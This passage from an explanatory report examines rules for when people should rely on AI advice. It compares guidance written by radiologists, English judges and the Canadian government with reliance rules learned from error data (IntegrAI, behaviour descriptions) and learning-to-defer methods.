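The reply successfully defends guideline 11 but weakens the argument for short general lists. If one form of explanation reduces over-reliance and another increases it, "Make clear why the system did what it did" doesn't help a designer choose between them, and an inspector would count both as following the guideline. Li and colleagues accept part of this when they recommend that teams test each way of carrying out a guideline with their own users. Kim and colleagues likewise say that designers should always test sources and similar cues before releasing them. A test of reliance has to include cases where the AI is wrong and count them separately. Asking people which version they prefer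 would not be an adequate test, because 64 out of 65 people in Li's survey chose the product with an explanation they had never seen.

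## Rules for AI use written by professions and institutions

Professional bodies, courts and governments now write their own rules on AI, based on the view that people who know the work and are responsible for its results should decide when to rely on AI. For example, one user of Google's Guidebook wanted medical-imaging examples, which radiologists are better placed than Google to supply.

### What people in the work know

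People who do the work know which errors do the most harm. An accuracy figure counts every mistake equally, but missing a brain bleed is much worse than taking a needless second look at a scan. The American College of Radiology, the main organisation of American radiologists, has put some of this knowledge into its *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, including two points that a general list for designers is unlikely to cover. It asks radiology practices to consider rules for switching a system off if its performance on children drops significantly, or if children's scans are repeatedly sent to the wrong system. It also notes that a misclassified result in a patient's online record could alarm the family.

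In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), senior judges in England and Wales advise against using AI tools to find new information that the user can't verify, but accept that the tools may be useful as a reminder of material the user would recognise as correct. The tool may be equally accurate for both uses, but a judge is more likely to catch a mistake in familiar material. A judge can look up every case a chatbot names, but in an unfamiliar area of law it is much harder to notice a case the chatbot left out.

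Finally, they have a reason to write good rules because they will be blamed for bad ones. The College holds practices and their users responsible and liable for care given with AI, and English judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Judges also have a constitutional argument for writing their own rules, since a government that told them how to weigh an AI's output would be interfering in their decisions. In reply to a parliamentary question in December 2025 about safeguards for AI in the courts, a justice minister, Baroness Levitt, said that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts: Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

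### How three bodies wrote their rules

The radiologists had the most elaborate process. Thirteen doctors wrote the practice parameter, ten for the American College of Radiology and three for the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. All such documents go through "field review", in which any member or collaborating society can comment. For the 2026 documents, the College took comments from 4 August to 26 September 2025. A committee of 40, including all 13 writers, dealt with the comments on the AI document. The College announced that its Council had then approved the parameter at its 2026 annual meeting. *ACR Practice Parameters and Technical Standards* gives a timeline of 24 months for the whole process.

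The text became stricter between drafts. In an earlier draft, titled *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the College said that practices "may" monitor how often users override a system. Under the version put to the Council, practices should log acceptances, rejections and overrides in a standard form. The earlier draft encouraged extra training once a system had been in use for some time, while the later one requires it after every new version of the system. The later draft also adds the rules on when to switch a system off and nearly all the material on children.

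Most of the instructions are for the practice as a whole. The practice should set up a group to oversee its AI, keep an inventory of systems and versions, and test each system on scans from the practice's own patients against targets agreed beforehand. It should also decide who has the authority to take a system offline. Individual radiologists have to know what the system is for, know its limits, and be able to judge whether its output is right.

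The evidence behind this guidance is thin. The College conducts literature searches for its practice parameters, but none of the 13 references in this one is an experiment on how radiologists respond to AI advice. One article is listed twice, and four others are about 3D printing, image reconstruction, faster MRI scanning and billing, which the draft had placed outside its scope. Most of the rest are other guidelines, standards and reference documents.

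The English judiciary's guidance on AI is seven pages long and applies to judges, their clerks and other support staff. Four senior judges, including the Lady Chief Justice and the lead judge for AI, signed the announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Judicial Guidance* (October 2025). The guidance describes no consultation and cites no studies. It remains the latest version, but in October 2026 the judiciary added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers how courts adopt and oversee AI tools.

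This statement has more experience behind it. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judiciary ran pilots on tasks such as summarising, transcribing and building chronologies to test how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. The responsible judge must now review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning or assessment of the evidence, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, and a steering group must assess each new tool or use before it can proceed.

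For public administration, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* is much longer and was last modified in August 2026. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat developed the principles behind it. The second version incorporates comments from colleagues inside government and experts outside it. The guide cites more evidence than the radiologists or the judges do, with over 30 footnotes, some on automation bias. Some of the material is old, however. For example, the guide still uses ChatGPT-3.5 to illustrate how training data goes out of date.

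Under the Canadian guide, federal institutions should start with low-risk uses, such as writing an email inviting colleagues to a team-building event, before considering riskier ones, such as summarising a client's information. Staff should take responsibility for what they produce, tell their manager that they used AI and review everything it generates. A one-page summary, the Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work*, lists what staff can and can't use the tools for.

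None of the three bodies reports having tested its rules on the people who are supposed to follow them.

### Same profession, different rules

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* compares judges' rules around the world. The rules differ a good deal, even between similar courts, which suggests that knowing the work isn't enough to settle them. In November 2024 the Chief Justice of New South Wales prohibited judges from using generative AI to formulate their reasons, to analyse evidence beforehand or even to proofread a judgment. English judges may use it as a secondary tool, and their guidance doesn't rule out proofreading. Colombia requires courts to disclose which AI tools they used in a decision, while England and New Zealand generally don't. The Supreme Court of Victoria had no plans for guidelines for its judges, because it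 expected to deal with many of the issues case by case under existing principles of fairness.

Timing may be part of the explanation, since the New South Wales rules are almost a year older than the current English ones. But courts also disagree about how much AI the public will tolerate in a courtroom, and knowing how accurate AI is wouldn't settle that. The Commission argues for guidelines mostly on the grounds that they would support public trust and teach judges about the risks, but they could do both without making anyone better at spotting wrong advice.

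Professions also have their own interests. In its draft, the College defined a qualified user of imaging AI as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI. This has a safety rationale, because someone who can't read a scan can't tell when the AI has misread it. But it also reserves the technology for people like the College's members, and the College has drafted model legislation on the same subject. Wright and colleagues had a similar worry about technology companies writing general guidelines. In both cases, the people who know the most about the subject also stand to gain from the rules.

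### Four forms of instruction

The instructions in the three documents take four main forms:

| Form | Radiologists | English judges | Canadian public servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden tasks | Don't diagnose with software meant only for triage, unless the practice has made an informed decision to | Summaries, presentations and emails are potentially useful; legal research and analysis are not recommended | Drafting and brainstorming are allowed; legal advice and fact-checking are not |
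| Duties to verify | Use AI only if you can accurately assess its output | Check any information before relying on it, and always read the underlying documents | Review all content, even if the tool seems reliable |
| Numerical thresholds | Each practice agrees its own targets before testing | None | Institutions should pause a tool that misses its performance targets, but the guide gives no figures |
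| Professional judgement | The practitioner makes the final decision about care | The judge decides the case and answers for the decision | Use your own judgement and expertise |

All three also restrict what users may enter into a tool. At Australia's Department of Finance, the classification of the data, not the task, determines which tool staff may use, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. Such rules are easy to follow because staff can see how a document is classified. They protect secret information, but a tool can still give a wrong answer to a prompt that contains none.

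### One disputed scan

Suppose a hospital's AI system flags a patient's head scan for possible bleeding in the brain, but the radiologist sees none.

A list of permitted tasks determines whether the flag should count as a diagnosis. If the system is only meant for triage, the flag is a reason to read the scan sooner, and the radiologist has now read it. If the system is meant for adults and the patient is a child, the practice should not have used it without first testing it on children. If the system is meant for diagnosis and the patient is an adult, the list permits its use but doesn't help decide whether the flag or the radiologist is right.

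A duty to verify prevents the radiologist from simply accepting the system's flag, but it is less clear what else it requires. A judge can settle whether a cited case exists by looking it up in an authoritative source, but the radiologist has no such source. Looking again at the place the system marked only repeats the reading that conflicts with the flag. A colleague's opinion or a later scan would add new information, but a general duty to verify doesn't specify either.

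An AI system can meet numerical accuracy thresholds and still be wrong about most of the scans it flags. Suppose the practice accepts only systems that catch at least 90% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 90% of the other scans, and this system just meets both targets. If 50 out of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the system flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 scans that show none. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right. This is why the College's draft asked users to understand how the prevalence of a disease affects an AI system's performance.

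Suppose radiologists at this hospital miss two of the 45 flagged bleeds and wrongly agree with five of the 95 false alarms. They then dismiss 92 flags, two of which are real bleeds. If a colleague rechecked all 92 and caught both, each bleed found would take 46 second looks. The extra reading is worthwhile if missing a bleed is more than 46 times as bad as doing a second look. Radiologists can judge that ratio better than a software company can, which is a good reason to have them write the rule. But the practice parameter contains no such calculation, and a practice could meet every target it had set without making one.

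If an AI system flags a bleed on a scan and the radiologist sees none, a rule that defers to professional judgement lets the radiologist report that there is no bleed. Such a rule doesn't determine whether colleagues will learn about the disagreement. The override should go into the practice's log, but the College only asks practices to consider whether radiologists should mention such disagreements in their reports. At some hospitals, the doctor treating the patient might never find out that a system had flagged the scan.

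After applying all four forms, the radiologist still doesn't know whether to ask for a second look. A practice could settle this with a workflow rule instead, sending every dismissed flag to another reader, as some screening protocols do with disagreements.

### The cost of checking everything

The duty to verify is the easiest of the four forms to write and the most open to objection. It applies equally to every output, so it doesn't identify where users should be especially careful. Checking every output may also take more time than the AI saves.

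Using AI saves time only if

**time to ask + time to check + (chance of an error × time to fix it) < time to do the task unaided**

An email that would take 15 minutes to write takes an average of 1 + 3 + 1.5 = 5.5 minutes with AI if asking takes one minute, checking takes three and one draft in ten needs a complete rewrite, so the tool is well worth using. A judge whose file takes five hours to read and another hour to summarise has less to gain. The judge must always read the underlying documents, so an AI summary can save at most the one hour, minus the time spent checking it. If checking takes 40 minutes, the saving on the six-hour job is 20 minutes, before fixing any errors.

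The lack of guidance on where errors are likely matters more when time is short. Suppose an official receives 100 AI-written summaries, ten of which contain a serious error, and has time to check only 20 properly. If they choose at random, they can expect to find two of the errors. If they knew of a group of 20 summaries that contained six of the errors, they could find all six in the same time. An instruction to check everything doesn't help the official choose, and they will break it whichever summaries they pick.

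The Canadian guide also has staff form their own views before asking an AI for ideas. This might protect their judgement, but it requires them to do much of the work first, and the approach had mixed results in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed.

Some of the Canadian rules are also hard to reconcile. Staff should not use generative AI when factual accuracy is needed, but they may use it to draft a briefing note if they make sure the content is accurate. Nearly all briefing notes need to be factually accurate. An official could reasonably read the two rules together as permission to use AI as long as they check the result, which again leaves them with the work of checking.

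The objection doesn't apply equally to all three documents, because they do name some areas where AI is less reliable. The English judges note that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American and historic law, which gives a judge a specific reason to doubt an answer on a point that has changed. The Canadian government says quality may differ between English and French, and its one-page summary lists arithmetic and emotional language as weaknesses. That summary dates from June 2025, and its warning about arithmetic is probably out of date.

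The best of these rules avoid the problem by focusing on what the user can check instead of where the AI makes errors. One of the Canadian rules reads: "If you can't confirm the quality of the content, don't use it." Officials can follow this rule without knowing where the AI goes wrong, as long as they know whether they would notice. For example, an official who isn't fluent in French should leave a French translation to a colleague who can check it. The English advice on legal research works the same way. These rules will sometimes stop people from using correct output because they can't check it. They also depend on people being honest with themselves about what they can check.

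### Responsibility without direction

Defenders of "verify everything" can reply that such a rule assigns responsibility even when it doesn't help people decide what to check. Suppose a judge relies on a case that a chatbot invented. The supplier is unlikely to accept responsibility, since many technology companies' terms of use, as the Canadian government notes, prohibit using their products for high-impact decisions. Without a rule, the judge could blame the tool while the court blamed the judge. A rule makes it clear beforehand that the judge is responsible, which gives the judge a reason to check and the losing party someone to hold to account.

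A rule about responsibility has an advantage over a rule about regions because it also covers errors nobody foresaw. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* goes further by requiring officials to be able to explain and justify their advice. A manager can test this before anything goes wrong by asking an official why a figure in a report is right.

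Making people responsible for checking AI output works only if they are able to check it. Under the English guidance, if people without a lawyer appear to have used a chatbot to prepare their documents, judges should ask what checks they made and tell them they are responsible for what they put to the court. The same paragraph says that such people rarely have the skills to verify legal information, and that a chatbot may be their only source of advice. Telling them they are responsible makes it clear who is to blame for an error, but it doesn't help them check the law.

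Accountability also requires that others can find out when someone used AI. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended requiring witnesses and experts to declare to the court any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports. Judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind their judgments, so although they are fully accountable if an AI summary misleads them, the losing party may never learn that they used one.

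The radiologists' rules come closest to giving those responsible the means to exercise that responsibility, because the practice has to test the system, train its users and be ready to switch it off. It is less clear how far the rules settle legal responsibility. The College describes its practice parameters as educational tools and cautions against using them in litigation to judge a doctor's decisions. The Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat one of the College's earlier standards as a national rule on who may perform a procedure. In an Arizona case, however, a concurring judge considered such documents useful for working out what duty a doctor owed. A practice that ignored the parameter and missed a bleed could not be sure which approach a court would take.

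The College also wants practices to learn from their disagreements with AI. Its registry, Assess-AI, covers a dozen uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds. It compares each system's output with the finding that a language model extracts from the radiologist's report, and hospitals can then investigate the cases where the two differ. But the radiologist may have seen the AI's answer before writing the report. If the radiologist accepted a wrong answer, the report matches the system's output, and the registry counts the error as a success. To find these errors, a practice needs cases in which it learned the right answer some other way, such as from a later scan or an operation.

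## Rules learned from data on human and AI errors

Reliance rules can also be derived from data on where AI systems and their users make mistakes. A rule's value depends on how many cases it covers and how accurate the AI and the person are on those cases, and an organisation can measure all three. It may learn things its staff don't know. For example, a radiologist who remembers one bad miss by an AI system may not know how often the system is right on similar scans, or how often colleagues are. Measurement could also help where a rule to "check everything" doesn't, by identifying the cases that most need checking.

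*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents the most complete method of this kind, an algorithm called IntegrAI. The algorithm turns records of past cases into short written rules, then turns those rules into lessons, without a human writer. Some of the same researchers had earlier asked users to describe the regions of the data themselves, but only half did so accurately.

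### From records to lessons

IntegrAI starts with a set of past cases and their right answers. For each case, the researchers record the answer a person gives with the AI switched off and, in a separate round with it on, whether a person relies on it. They also run the AI on every case. The cases must not come from the AI's training data, or the AI would look more accurate than it is.

The simple formula for a rule's value, p × c × (h − a), compares the user with someone who always accepts the AI. Real users already ignore the AI some of the time, so Mozannar and colleagues use the record of existing reliance to compare each rule with what people do now. If people trust the AI too little, a rule to use it can be as valuable as a rule to ignore it.

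Next, the algorithm places each case in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an image or text, so that similar items get similar lists. The numbers act as coordinates, so two photographs of wet streets at night are close together and a sunny motorway is farther away. For images, the researchers used CLIP, a network that puts pictures and sentences in the same space. The distance between a sentence and a picture shows roughly how well the sentence describes the picture.

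A region is everything within a certain distance of a centre point. The AI's answer counts as part of a case's position, so a region might cover night-time images in which the AI reports no traffic light. Each region comes with one instruction, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. For every candidate region, the algorithm estimates

**gain = sum over the region's cases of (loss if people act as they do now − loss if they follow the instruction)**

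In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In a region of 100 images, for example, the AI might be right on 50 and people working alone on 80. If people rely on the AI for a random half of these images, they can expect 25 + 40 = 65 right answers. If they followed an instruction to ignore the AI, they could expect 80, so the gain is 15.

Searching only for gain might produce regions too small to matter, or too large and mixed for anyone to learn from. Mozannar and colleagues therefore set a minimum and maximum size, a minimum gain, and a minimum share of cases for which the same action is best. In one set of tests, a region had to hold between 1% and 20% of all cases, and the same action had to be best for at least 80% of the cases in it. The algorithm adds one region at a time, adjusting its centre and boundary to raise the gain. Where regions overlap,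 the majority instruction applies, and outside the regions people carry on as before.

At this stage a region is only a set of coordinates. To describe it in words, the algorithm gives a large language model captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and asks for a description that separates them. It then looks for two counterexamples: the case outside the region that fits the description best, and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and asks again. Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of empty highways at night. The first description left out the emptiness, because captions mention cars when they are present but not when they are absent. The search then found a busy city street at night, which fitted the description but lay outside the region, and the final description specified that the highway was uncongested.

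Users then learn the regions in a series of lessons. They first try a typical case with the AI's answer available, then find out whether they and the AI were right. After that, they see the description of the region, the instruction, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Before involving any learners, the researchers tested the two halves of the algorithm separately. A user who perfectly followed ten learned rules would be wrong on 17.8% of traffic-light images, compared with about 19% for rules from three other ways of finding regions. On two sets of texts, IntegrAI did no better than a standard method that groups similar cases. The researchers also simulated an AI and users whose strengths lay in known regions, to test whether the algorithm could find those regions. It scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale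 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what random grouping would score. Most of the other methods scored even lower. An algorithm can evidently find regions that reduce errors without finding the pattern that produced them. Users may struggle to learn such regions even when the regions are described well.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

In the first experiment with users, people decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. An object-detection system gave its answer, its confidence and a box around any light it found. Twenty-five people supplied the initial records, from which IntegrAI found ten regions. The researchers then tested groups of 50 online workers, who judged 20 images in each condition.

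The second experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model far weaker than today's, gave the advice and explained each answer in a sentence. IntegrAI supplied seven regions.

Some participants took the lessons. Some saw recommendations, where the screen showed the relevant rule whenever a case fell into a learned region. Others had both or neither.

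| | Traffic lights: accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Exam questions: accuracy | Used the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |
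| With lessons from another method | 80.4% | 24.4% | – | – |

"Used the AI's answer" is how often people pressed a button to adopt it.

On traffic lights, people who took the lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than people who had the AI but no lessons. This was the only significant improvement in either experiment (p = 0.042 after correction for the number of comparisons). People who took the lessons were also more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, which looks like complementary performance, and they took about two seconds less per image than people who had the AI but no lessons.

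It is less clear that the learned rules caused the gain. The last row gives results for people who practised on regions from an older method, with feedback on their answers but no descriptions. They did not do significantly better than people without lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that IntegrAI's regions taught something beyond familiarity with the task. But scores after the two kinds of lesson differ by only 2.2 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment can't show that one kind was better than the other. Practice with feedback may account for part of the gain.

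When people who had taken the lessons also saw the recommendations, they adopted the AI's answer on two-thirds of images instead of a quarter, and took longer. Their accuracy was 79.9%, lower than with the lessons alone.

The lessons didn't help people on exam questions. People who saw only recommendations scored 69.8%, below the AI itself, and spent about six seconds longer on each question. The difference from people with plain AI advice was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.10), so it may be due to chance.

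Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of benefit. The AI was 20 points more accurate than the people, which leaves few regions where ignoring it would help. GPT-3.5's explanations also often included signs of uncertainty, such as a note that the question lacked information, so people already had a clue about which answers to doubt. The comparison was also demanding, because everyone in both experiments, with or without lessons, first read a card about the AI. In the traffic-light experiment, the card gave the average accuracy of people and of the AI, and the AI's accuracy on six kinds of image. People without lessons were therefore better informed than most users of AI products.

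### Short descriptions of AI behaviour

A simpler option is to tell people how well the AI does on a certain kind of case and let them decide what to do about it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. They set out three principles for writing them, based on earlier research:

- Actionable: the user should learn whether to override the AI and what to do instead.
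- Simple: people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to define, and too much detail makes its errors harder to spot.
- Significant: a description should cover a common or serious failure, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

Their experiment had 225 crowdworkers and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one difficult group and one of five in another. A third of the participants worked without the AI and a third worked with it. The rest worked with the AI and also saw a description beside each of the ten difficult cases, such as a statement that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of case.

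In the bird task, the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell them apart on their own, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answer. They recovered when they also saw a description. This is the study's clearest evidence that a short warning can prevent over-reliance. The bird task was also the only one in which people with descriptions achieved complementary performance.

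In the review task, the descriptions did not help on the difficult cases. The AI was right about one in five of the reviews that had more than three exclamation marks, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants who knew this still didn't know what to do. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on those reviews would have been right four times out of five. The description gave a correct figure, but participants had to work out this strategy themselves, and an explicit instruction might have helped more.

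The satellite images were easy enough that people were about 90% accurate on their own. People corrected most of the AI's errors even without a description, so descriptions could help only a little.

Overall accuracy was significantly higher with the AI and descriptions than without the AI in two of the three tasks. The more relevant comparison is between using the AI with descriptions and using it without them, and here the researchers found no significant difference in overall accuracy in any task. They suggest that descriptions also make people rely more on the AI in cases the descriptions don't cover, because knowing where it fails makes it seem more dependable everywhere else. The averages are consistent with this, but with only about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect or exaggerated one.

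Cabrera and colleagues argue that known failures are often difficult to fix, because repairing one fault in a neural network can create others and the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find. Until developers fix a failure, describing it to users can protect them.

In both studies, people have to recognise when to apply what they have read. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI systems, recommends showing users a record of the AI's successes and failures in each domain, updated as they work, instead of only a summary beforehand. Its participants rarely overruled the AI. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both available AI answers.

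### Why the exam lessons failed

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, the closest thing to a replication of IntegrAI's exam experiment, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what went wrong with that experiment. They checked each stage in turn, starting with whether there were any regions to find.

The researchers grouped questions by existing labels, such as the exam subject, and looked for groups in which the AI was wrong at least a third of the time. For each group they also calculated coverage, the share of all the AI's errors that fell within it. GPT-3.5 had many such groups. It reached this error rate in every mathematics subject, and two health subjects accounted for 36.7% of its errors in health. A lack of error-prone groups therefore doesn't explain why the lessons failed.

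Stringham and colleagues next tested whether the descriptions were at fault. They adapted IntegrAI to look only for AI failures and had a language model score, from 1 to 5, how well its descriptions matched the known groups. Its average score never exceeded 3.25 for any combination of model and question set. In the researchers' judgment, a description that scores 3 often leaves out something important. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, and scored about 4.5 on the mathematics subjects. The researchers conclude that poor descriptions may have made the lessons useless.

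Their own user study, however, suggests that the quality of the descriptions was not the only reason they failed in the original experiment. They taught 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, using the same descriptions, which were only partly right. They measured whether people could tell when to avoid the AI, instead of whether they answered correctly. Eighteen of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large.

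People who know that the AI is probably wrong may still not know the right answer. Participants in the original experiment got barely half the exam questions right on their own, so even someone who had learned the lessons well might not have a better answer than the AI's. Stringham and colleagues regard this as an open problem and argue that researchers should measure recognition separately from accuracy. This is sensible for research because it shows which stage failed, but an employer would still care more about accuracy.

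Participants in the study judged the same 20 questions before and after the lessons. No control group judged them twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may come from judging the questions a second time.

People's accuracy at anticipating the AI's failures also improved unevenly. It rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The lessons mostly helped with subjects the descriptions mentioned. Where accuracy fell, people seemed to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply, so even an accurate description can lower accuracy on questions it doesn't cover.

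When participants in the original exam experiment saw recommendations, software decided for them whether each question belonged to a region. Their accuracy still didn't improve, so better matching of questions to regions would probably not have been enough on its own to improve accuracy with GPT-3.5 on these questions.

### Experts and newer models

Everyone who learned rules in these studies was a crowdworker or a student. Cabrera and colleagues note that professionals may spot more of an AI's failures unaided and take less notice of descriptions, and that they might act more cautiously when mistakes have real consequences. But experts might benefit more from rules, since they are more likely to have a good answer of their own when they follow a rule to ignore the AI. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

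For newer AI systems, researchers have worked more on finding errors than on teaching people about them. *EvalTree* (2025) lists in plain language the capabilities a language model is weak at, such as analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry, and lets the developer choose how poor performance must be to count as a weakness. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches automatically for clusters of failures. It found more clusters in models with higher error rates (r = 0.864), so a more accurate model tends to have fewer kinds of failure to teach people about.

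Stringham and colleagues found the same pattern on a set of school mathematics problems. By their one-in-three standard, GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a newer model that others have since overtaken, had one group, covering 11.2%. Users would have only one rule to learn for GPT-4o, but even if they learned it perfectly, they would have no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors.

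Lists of a model's weaknesses also don't show whether the user would do any better, which a reliance rule needs to take into account. Recording what people can do alone may be IntegrAI's most useful idea, but it is also the most expensive part.

### The data behind a learned rule

Unaided answers are easy to collect from crowdworkers looking at blurred photographs, but a hospital would have to ask radiologists to read scans with the AI switched off. As with the College of Radiology's registry, reports written with the AI on can't replace these readings, because a rule learned from such reports could repeat the errors that the radiologist and the AI share.

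Right answers can be just as hard to get. Banks, for example, usually can't find out whether applicants they turned down would have repaid. When nobody knows the right answer, researchers may use the majority opinion of several experts, but a rule learned this way steers people towards agreeing with their colleagues and can't reveal a mistake they all make.

The problem gets worse as AI systems become more accurate. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, a thousand cases with known answers would contain only about 20 of its errors, and a region with 11% of the errors, like GPT-4o's, would contain about two. Two errors are too few to show whether the region is real. An organisation would need tens of thousands of cases, with human answers for a large share of them, to learn a rule that prevented a small fraction of a small number of errors. Those errors may be serious enough to justify the effort,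 but the method suits frequent, checkable decisions much better than rare or disputed ones.

The rules also describe an average user. IntegrAI used data on how 25 people already relied on the AI to derive its regions, then taught those regions to other people. Someone with unusually good night vision would get the same advice about dark images as everyone else. Mozannar and colleagues suggest tailoring the lessons to each learner, which would require data on each one.

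### Estimating when to call in a human

Much of the difficulty with IntegrAI comes from having to describe regions in words that people can remember. Software can apply a rule without such descriptions. In a family of methods called learning to defer, a model decides for each case whether the AI or a human should answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, who hoped to make joint decisions more accurate and fairer, and by Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020. Mozannar and colleagues say they would have used learning to defer if accuracy had been their only goal.

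In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that an expert can know something the AI doesn't and still not be worth consulting, because that knowledge may not change the decision. They define boundary regret as the expected loss from sticking with the AI's preferred action after hearing the human's opinion, and prove that it equals the value of asking for that opinion.

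Suppose an AI puts a patient's chance of disease at 40%, and a radiologist's reading would raise this to 70% a third of the time and lower it to 25% otherwise. If missing a disease is as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat when the chance is above one half. Using the AI alone, the doctor would not treat, and the radiologist's reading would change that decision a third of the time. Over 100 such patients, consulting the radiologist would raise the number of right decisions from 60 to about 73. If a miss is instead five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the chance is above one in six. The reading is then just as informative but has no value, because the doctor would treat at 25%, 40% or 70%.

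Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that an AI system and five board-certified radiologists had assessed for five conditions. Each radiologist's colleagues supplied the right answer by majority vote. With room to send only 20% of cases to the radiologist, and with both kinds of error equally bad, the rules compared as follows:

| Which cases go to the radiologist | Extra right decisions per 100 cases |
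|---|---|
| Highest estimated boundary regret | 16.4 |
| AI's probability closest to the treatment threshold | 14.4 |
| Radiologist expected to add the most information | 9.2 |
| Chosen at random | 7.6 |

The second rule is much simpler than the first because it needs no data on radiologists, and it gets most of the benefit. When a miss was counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, which is closer to how a hospital would weigh them, the two rules performed almost equally well at this budget. When a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a miss, hardly any cases were worth sending. Even among the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed most, the estimated value was zero for 97%.

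A hospital could reasonably conclude that it should decide how bad each error is, send doubtful cases near the resulting threshold for review, and collect data on individual radiologists only if that isn't enough. But the figures are probably too optimistic, because no radiologist saw the AI's advice or had the chance to misuse it. The study used only existing readings and combined the radiologist's answer with the AI's using a formula.

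Learning to defer also avoids the problem of description, but it still depends on suitable data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists among its method's limitations that it needs labelled examples with the experts' answers and assumes that neither the cases nor the experts' behaviour will change.

A human can take over part of a case instead of all of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which parts a person should judge. Their rule scores each part by multiplying how much the human's judgement of it matters for the outcome by how much that judgement varies in ways the AI can't predict. If an AI is always too generous by the same amount, software can correct for it.

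They applied the rule to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper. Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's assessments were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.48, and the AI's assessments plus human judgements on three aspects did equally well. Asking people to judge the aspects on which they seemed most likely to disagree with the AI worked considerably worse.

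The three aspects were the same for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance. Tan and colleagues also compared the learned rule with a fixed list that began with those three, and the list performed just as well. Experienced reviewers might have written that list without any data, but the measurements still helped because they ruled out other plausible rules and showed that three aspects were enough. Like Shah's study, this one was retrospective. A language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, which probably makes the result look better than it is, and nobody measured whether selective reviewing saved time.

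The learned rule never selected ethics for human review. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so human judgements on it hardly varied, and a rule based on variation couldn't detect its importance. Tan and colleagues recommend that the body responsible for the decision identify such subjects in advance and always have a person assess them. In their data, doing this for ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

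## Rules built into the workflow

In learning to defer, software decides when a case needs a human, so nobody has to remember a rule. Supporters of workflow rules would apply this idea much more widely. They think a rule about relying on AI works best when the organisation or its software carries it out, because this brings c, the compliance rate in the formula for a rule's gain, close to 1. For example, if the software puts a doubtful scan in a colleague's queue, the radiologist doesn't have to remember to ask for a second opinion.

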